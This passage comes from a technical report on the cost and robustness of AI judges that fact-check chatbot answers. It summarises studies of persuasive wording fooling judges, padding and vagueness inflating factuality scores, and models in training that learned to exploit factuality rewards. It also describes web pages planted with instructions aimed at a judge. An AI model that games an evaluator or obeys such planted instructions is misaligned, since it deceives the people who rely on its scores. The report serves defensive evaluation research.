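Calculations are cheap whichever model the judge uses. OpenAI charges 3 cents for 20 minutes of its smallest code environment, and one session can run all the programs needed for an answer. A developer can also run short calculations on an ordinary computer for almost nothing. These low costs favor the hybrid's rule for arithmetic.

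### Several checks in one call

Batching means asking a model to make several checks in one call, so it reads the output only once. Peng and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with RuVerBench, a benchmark in which a judge decides whether a text meets a given criterion. The texts are research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents' work, which average 49,400. The judges only read the texts, so the results concern the reading part of a check.

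The test covered six models and a fifth of the benchmark. For research reports, batching helped slightly in some cases and hurt slightly in others. For coding records, every model became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. This is probably because the evidence for each criterion is scattered across tool calls, edits and failed attempts. *EAVer* did gain from grouping claims, but the claims in each group concerned a single subject and could share evidence.

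Current prices weaken the case for batching. If GPT-6.2 Sol judges four criteria in separate calls, it reads the coding record four times, which costs about 40 cents. A single batched call costs about 10 cents. But if the developer places the record at the start of every prompt and has OpenAI store it, the developer pays only 5% of the normal input price for the record on later calls. The four separate calls then cost about 14 cents, assuming the storage charge replaces the normal charge on the first call. Avoiding a loss of ten points therefore costs only about four cents more than batching.

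Another way to spend money is to run the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. On RuVerBench, most of the gain came within three to five votes. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only 16% to 21% of their errors on average, so a vote from a different model might help more than another from the same one. The voting test used one model at a time, so it didn't compare the two.

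### Records too long to reread

The records of research agents can be far longer. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected records from 90 tasks, and the records averaged 8.2 million tokens each, more than any model can read in one call. Reading one in pieces with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $16.40 for input alone, and rereading it for every check would multiply that cost.

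Their system, DeepVerifier, reduces the number of checks in four steps:

1. A model summarises the record, listing the sources the agent visited at each step and what it found there.
2. The model compares the summary with a list of 13 common types of failure and notes suspicious behavior, such as relying on a secondary source.
3. It writes at most three questions that could confirm or refute the doubtful claims, and an agent with web search and code execution answers them.
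4. A judge reads the summary, the suspected errors and the answers, and scores the original answer from 1 to 4.

Wan and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on web tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Their percentages imply that 42 of 90 answers were wrong. DeepVerifier, which uses targeted questions, caught 30 of them and rejected 10 correct answers. An agent without those questions caught 20 and rejected three correct answers. It tended to solve the whole task again and repeat the original mistakes. A judge that looked nothing up caught six and rejected no correct answers.

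DeepVerifier can limit spending without giving up detection, but it raises more false alarms. Wan and colleagues give no dollar figures, and the summary step still has to process the whole record once. They also let the research agent retry after a rejection. Accuracy on the full GAIA set rose from about 52% to 60% by the fourth round of feedback but was 59% after ten, so the later rounds cost money without improving accuracy.

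### An audit, a benchmark and a training run

How much these savings matter depends on how many claims a developer has to check. The table multiplies the 2024 costs per claim by the number of claims in three workloads: an audit of one report with 100 claims, a benchmark of 1,000 answers with 30 claims each, and a training run that scores a million such answers.

| System | Audit | Benchmark | Training run |
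|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4o | $1.66 | $497 | $497,000 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o | $0.71 | $212 | $212,000 |
| SAFE, GPT-4o-mini | $0.60 | $180 | $180,000 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o-mini | $0.06 | $18 | $18,000 |

Letting the judge skip searches saves less than a dollar in the audit, so it makes more sense to have a strong model check every claim and a person review the claims it flags. Having people check all 100 claims at $10 each would cost $1,000.

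Testing one chatbot on the benchmark costs $285 more with SAFE than with FIRE with GPT-4o. That may be a fair price for giving every chatbot the same checks, but the difference grows to about $14,000 for 50 chatbots. A pipeline with one search per claim would keep the procedure fixed and remove much of the extra cost.

Cost and delay become serious problems in training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that VeriScore, which checks every claim it extracts, used about 33 searches and 336,000 input tokens, apparently for each response. With GPT-6.2 Sol and Serper at $1 per 1,000 searches, checking one response would cost about 74 cents, and checking a million would cost $740,000. With GPT-6 Luna at its Flex rate and the cheapest Serper plan, checking a million would cost about $27,000, but a cheaper model may make more mistakes.

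VeriScore originally took two minutes per response, or almost four years for a million responses scored one after another. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut the time per response to under five seconds by sending extraction, search and verification requests in parallel. They used the faster version only for training and kept the original for the final evaluation, partly to show that the model had not just learned to score well with one version of the judge.

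A discretionary judge is harder to speed up this way because its next query may depend on the last result. If training waits for a whole group of responses, one long investigation can delay the rest. A limit on the number of checks is therefore more useful here than in an audit.

The other option is to do the time-consuming work before training. The method in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* takes 20 hours to prepare checklists and train reward models, which then score responses without web searches. Scoring took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward based on FActScore. The preparation can be reused. Developers could also run a full verification pipeline on a random sample of responses to look for false claims that repeatedly go unpenalized.

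### When another check is worth its price

*Stop or Clarify?* (2026) treats fact-checking as a repeated choice between stopping and getting more evidence, and recommends continuing only when the estimated value exceeds the cost. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) proves that when verification is costly, the cheapest way to find one successful candidate is to verify only those whose chance of success is above a break-even threshold. The proof assumes these chances are known, but a judge has to estimate them.

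For a claim that the judge would otherwise accept, a check is worth running if

p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·A + c.

As before, p is the chance that the claim is false, d is the check's detection rate, and f is its false-alarm rate. H is the harm from a missed error, A is the cost of a false alarm, and c is the price of the check, all in dollars.

Suppose the interest figure has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a program can check it without error for 0.6 cents. Running the program is worthwhile if missing the error would do more than 12 cents of harm. For the founding year, suppose the chance of error is 2%, a search costs 1.5 cents, and a person spends a dollar's worth of time on each false alarm. With the rates for FIRE with one required search (d = 0.78 and f = 0.19), the search is worthwhile only if a wrong year would do at least about $13 of harm. Almost all of that threshold comes from false alarms,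 and it would be about $12 even if the search were free.

In FIRE's experiment, requiring one search added only 41 cents to the bill for 631 claims. If each false alarm cost a dollar, the 14 extra ones would bring the added cost to $14.41, or $2.40 for each of the six extra errors caught. Cheaper searches would barely change that figure, but reading the search results more accurately could lower it considerably.

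## Which design resists persuasive outputs?

A persuasive but false output can make an AI judge confident enough to skip a check, and it can affect how the judge interprets the result of a check it does run. Suppose the savings answer includes this argument for its interest figure: "4% a year for ten years is 40%, so $1,000 becomes $1,400." A judge with a calculator may not use it. Even if it runs the calculation and gets $1,480.24, it may decide that the answer was only meant as an estimate.

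The detection rate formula, D = q·d + (1 − q)·d₀, shows how these effects combine. In the earlier example, D fell from 66% to 54% when the judge checked only 10% of the false claims instead of 40%. It falls just as far if confident prose lowers d₀, the share of errors the judge catches by reading alone, from 0.5 to 0.3. If the prose has both effects, D falls to 36%, because the judge relies on reading more often and reads less critically. A mandatory pipeline keeps q at 1 for every claim it extracts, so persuasion can lower its detection rate only by reducing d or disrupting the extraction.

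### Appeals and plausible reasons

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether persuasive language raises the marks for wrong mathematics in *Can You Trick the Grader?*. They had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, then added sentences that flattered the judge, claimed expert approval or appealed to the judge's past verdicts. Fourteen judges without tools marked each solution from 0 to 5, with and without the additions. On one benchmark, the average mark GPT-3.5 Turbo gave rose from 3.88 to 4.19, an increase of 8%. When GPT-4o was the judge, the largest increase was 4.2%.

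Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but their results for GPT-4o are mixed. Persuasive additions lowered its average mark in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and claims of majority support lowered it on all six benchmarks. A more worrying result is that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the faulty solutions around 4 out of 5 before any persuasion was added, although partial credit may explain some of that.

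Newer judges seem to resist some of these appeals. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave the same tests to judges from 2024 and 2026. They call a judge biased if a cue clearly changes more than 5 in 100 verdicts beyond those that change when they resend the same prompt. By that rule, none of the five 2026 language models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, was biased by claims that most people preferred the worse answer.

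Emotional tone and invented citations still changed the judges' verdicts. The citations had this effect when attached to the better answer, which suggests that the judges distrusted them. On factual questions, padding and changes of tone lowered the five judges' accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. However, both answers in each of these pairs were meant to be correct and differed mainly in clarity, so the tests measure sensitivity to style rather than willingness to accept a false claim.

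Ordinary explanations may be a bigger problem than obvious rhetoric. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. They changed the explanation but kept the image, question and answer the same. The table shows average rejection rates for 96 wrong and 84 correct answers.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
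|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques but worked no better than a plain justification. All three kinds of explanation made the judges more willing to accept any answer, but did not clearly change their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

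The effect also varied by model. The eight open models rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often, while GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 35% to 27% with a plain justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, though Luna was susceptible on a second set of questions.

These judges could see the image throughout, so the experiment helps show how persuasion affects the way judges interpret evidence. An image is harder to interpret than a number from a calculator, which may make the effect larger. But the effect also appeared on easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time. On those questions, persuasive arguments lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

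Cai and colleagues gave the judges no tools, so they couldn't measure whether explanations lead a judge to skip checks. But they found that when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding an explanation led it to accept the answer in 36% to 39% of cases. In 23% of cases, it switched all the way to "definitely correct". This suggests that a judge that searches only when it is unsure might reverse a correct verdict without running a search.

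### When the reasoning helps the judge

An explanation can also expose a mistake. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions, and it got 23.2% right. Judges without tools then saw either the answer alone or the answer with Qwen's reasoning. Tu and colleagues report each kind of error as a share of all answers, and the table converts these figures into detection and false-alarm rates.

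| Judge | Detection, answer only | Detection, with reasoning | False alarms, answer only | False alarms, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% |

The small judge accepted most wrong answers once it saw the reasoning behind them. Claude rejected far more of them, but it also rejected 44% of the correct answers, perhaps because a weak model can reach a right answer through poor reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning. A judge that detects flaws in a weak model's reasoning may therefore still accept a stronger model's wrong answers.

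Tu and colleagues also found that judges respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads. Inserting true but irrelevant facts at the start lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 49% to 18%, although the answers had not changed.

*C2-Faith* (2026) examined o4-mini's comments as a judge of faulty reasoning steps. The model usually named a contradiction or a missing inference when it caught an error, but tended to affirm that the step followed, without testing it, when it missed one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that argument quality sometimes strongly affected even large models' decisions on hard legal questions. A better argument can be a good reason to change a verdict on an open legal question, but it is a much worse reason to believe that a quotation appears in a report.

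### SAGE's search loop

Outside evidence is the obvious remedy for a judge that tends to believe what it reads. In *SAGE*, a separate paper from their work on abstention, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested this remedy on short answers to factual questions. Without evidence, the judges accepted too many wrong answers, and Badshah and colleagues warn that such judges also make up support for their verdicts. In one example, a chatbot named the wrong singer for a television theme song, and the judges without search accepted the answer. Sometimes a model accepted a wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly itself.

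SAGE (Search-Augmented Evaluation) requires three rounds of search for every answer:

1. **Write a query.** The first query comes from the question alone, without the chatbot's answer. Later queries also draw on what the judge has found.
2. **Search.** A web search returns up to three short excerpts.
3. **Summarise.** The model condenses the excerpts.
4. **Reflect.** The model compares the summary with the answer and notes what is still missing.

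After the third round, the judge reads the answer and the full search record, then accepts or rejects the answer. A confident answer can affect the reflections, the later queries based on them, and the final verdict, but it can't prevent the searches or influence the first query.

The next table uses Cohen's kappa to show how closely GPT-4o mini agreed with human graders when it judged its own answers. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that require several facts.

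| Judge | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, without summary or reflection | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One round of SAGE | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds of SAGE | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Search also raised agreement with human labels in all 18 combinations of judge, answering model and question set for which Badshah and colleagues measured it. The first search brought the largest gain. More rounds didn't always help, and a fourth round lowered performance by adding redundant and irrelevant material. The models are now old, and stronger judges may accept fewer wrong answers without search.

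SAGE shows that required searches can correct a judge's tendency to accept what it is told, but Badshah and colleagues didn't vary how persuasive the answers were. Their review of 100 errors shows where persuasion could still do harm. In 32 cases, the search found accurate evidence, but the judge misread it or reasoned badly from it. In another 13, the evidence was unclear, and the judge relied on its memory and made up support.

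### Checking claims without the prose

Mandatory pipelines can also defend against persuasion by separating each claim from the text around it. SAFE's final step uses only one rewritten fact and the search results for it, not the whole answer. In the savings example, the checker would receive the claim that $1,000 at 4%, compounded yearly for ten years, becomes $1,400, but not the argument that made it seem obvious.

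Cai and colleagues' results partly support this approach. Their judges rejected more wrong answers when no explanation came with them. On a scale from 0 to 1, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 0.14 when answer and explanation were separate, and by 0.20 to 0.23 when the researchers merged them into a single response.

But removing the explanations also made the judges reject more correct answers, so it mainly made them stricter. It can also take away useful evidence, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 caught more errors when they could see the reasoning. Separating claims from the prose is therefore most useful for a judge that is easily swayed, and it may make a stronger judge worse at finding mistakes.

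A pipeline can keep part of that evidence by checking the explanation's claims separately. If a chatbot supports a false date with a false account of an event, the pipeline can check both. This works less well when the explanation is true but misleading. For example, a calculator would confirm that "ten times 4% is 40%", even though that is the wrong calculation for compound interest. The pipeline would still catch the incorrect $1,400, but it would also give the answer credit for the reasoning behind it.

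The protection also starts only after extraction. The model that extracts the claims has to read the original text, so the wording can still influence which claims reach the checker.

### Satisfying a known procedure

A fixed procedure is also predictable, and an output can score well on it without being informative. Suppose the savings answer keeps its false interest figure but adds 16 trivial truths, such as the number of months in a year. The share of supported claims rises from 3 out of 4 (0.75) to 19 out of 20 (0.95), and F1@6 rises from 0.60 to 0.97. The measure of completeness doesn't prevent this because it counts supported facts whether or not anyone needed them.

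Vague wording can also raise a score. If the answer is only that the money "grows considerably", an extractor that drops uncheckable statements will remove the sentence. F1@6 then rises to 0.67, the same score as when the splitting step lost the interest claim. A correct figure would have raised F1@6 to 0.80, so the completeness measure penalises vagueness somewhat, but the vague answer still scores higher than the one with the wrong figure.

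Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Core*, that padding a response with obvious or repeated claims could inflate FActScore and similar measures. Their remedy is to select informative claims that don't repeat one another and score only those. In the savings example, removing the 16 trivial truths would bring precision back to 0.75. The filter doesn't remove every irrelevant claim, though, since an obscure fact about the bank's architecture can be informative but useless to a saver.

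The problem becomes more serious when the score is a training reward, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues describe in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When they used a factuality score directly as the reward, the model learned to exploit it in several ways, including by giving less detailed or less relevant answers, which contained fewer errors partly because they offered less information.

Chen and colleagues replaced the reward with one that combined factual precision, level of detail and relevance. Across six benchmarks, the resulting model's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower on average, and its answers contained 23% more detail. Overall helpfulness didn't decline. However, the new reward added a language model's judgment of relevance, which persuasive answers may be able to sway.

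Supporters of discretion can fairly say that a judge reading the whole answer would notice padding and evasion. All five 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked down the better answer when it was padded. A pipeline that counts supported facts could reward the same padding. Because the two designs have different weaknesses, a developer could use a judge that reads the whole answer to assess relevance and completeness, and a pipeline to determine which claims are true.

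### Planted evidence

Neither design is safe if the evidence a judge finds on the web is dishonest. Someone can publish a page to support a false claim, and a page can contain instructions aimed at the judge. A mandatory pipeline can't skip a search that leads to such a page, while a discretionary judge may trust the page and stop searching.

Many current systems have little protection against false pages. SAGE has no explicit way to assess a source's credibility, so it can't discount several pages that agree on something false. Findeis and colleagues' system also relies on the model's judgment of the search results, with no separate verification. Tao and Yin's experiments with corrupted tools showed that repeating a check doesn't help if the new evidence is corrupted too.

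Developers can reduce the risk by limiting important checks to trusted sources, requiring independent confirmation and treating retrieved text as evidence, never as instructions. None of these measures removes the risk entirely. Calculations on numbers taken from the answer avoid this threat because they don't need the web.

### What required checks remove

Persuasion can't talk a hybrid judge out of the checks its rules require, but it can still influence whether the judge checks anything else.

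The table below extends the example from the start of the section. It assumes that half the false claims are of kinds the hybrid must check, and that the mandatory pipeline extracts every claim. Persuasive wording lowers q and d₀ as before. In the last column, it also lowers d from 0.9 to 0.7. All values are invented.

| Design | Plain wording | Persuasive wording, d = 0.9 | Persuasive wording, d = 0.7 |
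|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary judge | 66% | 36% | 34% |
| Hybrid judge | 78% | 63% | 52% |
| Hybrid, persuasion hides a fifth of the required claims from the router | 78% | 58% | 48% |
| Mandatory pipeline | 90% | 90% | 70% |

Under these assumptions, the pipeline catches the most errors in every column, but it loses 20 points in the last column because its result depends entirely on how well the judge reads the evidence. The discretionary judge loses little more when d falls because it already checks very little. The table excludes false alarms, which could change which design is preferable.

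The third row covers pressure on the router. In Findeis and colleagues' agent, the model that selects tools also reads the response, so the response's wording could affect whether the model rates a search as likely to help. RewardAgent's router reads only the user's instruction, so it misses calculations that the chatbot adds unprompted, but nothing in the response can make it skip a check. A designer could combine the two approaches by letting the response add checks but never remove any that the instruction calls for.

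The other remaining weakness is in how the judge reads the tools' results. The final step in Findeis and colleagues' agent shows the judge both original responses along with those results, so a well-written response has another chance to influence the verdict. Even without any attempt at persuasion, judges don't always make good use of correct information. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), judges scored AI agents' sequences of tool calls, and the researchers compared their scores with a program's. When the judges also saw the correct sequence, GPT-5.4's agreement with the program fell by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9.

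For simple results, such as a sum or an exact quotation, software can make the comparison instead of a model, and the designer can make any mismatch binding. The prose being judged then can't influence the check or its effect on the verdict. Only a small share of claims can be checked this way, and most web searches still need a model to decide what a page supports.

For those searches, one model could check the claim alone against the evidence before a second model reads the full answer. The second model could use the context to raise concerns, such as a missing condition, but it would need new evidence, not just persuasive wording, to overturn a finding that the claim is false. Nobody has tested this arrangement against persuasive outputs.

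### The missing comparison

None of the studies found for this report compares mandatory, discretionary and hybrid judges on the same persuasive outputs. Hwang, Lukassen, Cai, Tu and their colleagues tested judges without search or code, while Badshah and colleagues tested judges with search but did not vary the wording. The antibody judges that caught every violation had tools, but none of the text they judged was written to mislead them. The case for required checks therefore rests on combining results from different experiments.

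Researchers could test the designs by writing each answer in three versions with the same claims: one in plain language, one with a plausible explanation and one with openly persuasive wording. Half of the answers would contain a known error. The same current model would judge all the versions under each design, with the same tools and a log of every check. Researchers could then use the log to see whether persuasive wording makes the judge skip checks of false claims, which existing studies have not measured.

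To isolate the effect on reading, the researchers would save the tool results from the plain versions and give the same results to judges that see the persuasive versions. Since the evidence would be identical, any drop in detection would come from how the judges read it. A further condition would hide the answer's prose from the model that reads the results. The researchers should report false alarms for every condition, because Cai and colleagues' judges changed how readily they accepted answers without becoming clearly better or worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

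A fixed set of outputs would still favor the pipeline, because text written to impress a reader doesn't exploit how a pipeline counts claims. The researchers could also train a small model against each design in a closed test environment and have people check what it learns to write. If the model trained against the discretionary judge becomes more convincing while the one trained against the pipeline becomes vaguer or more padded, the detection rate alone would not show which judge led to better answers.
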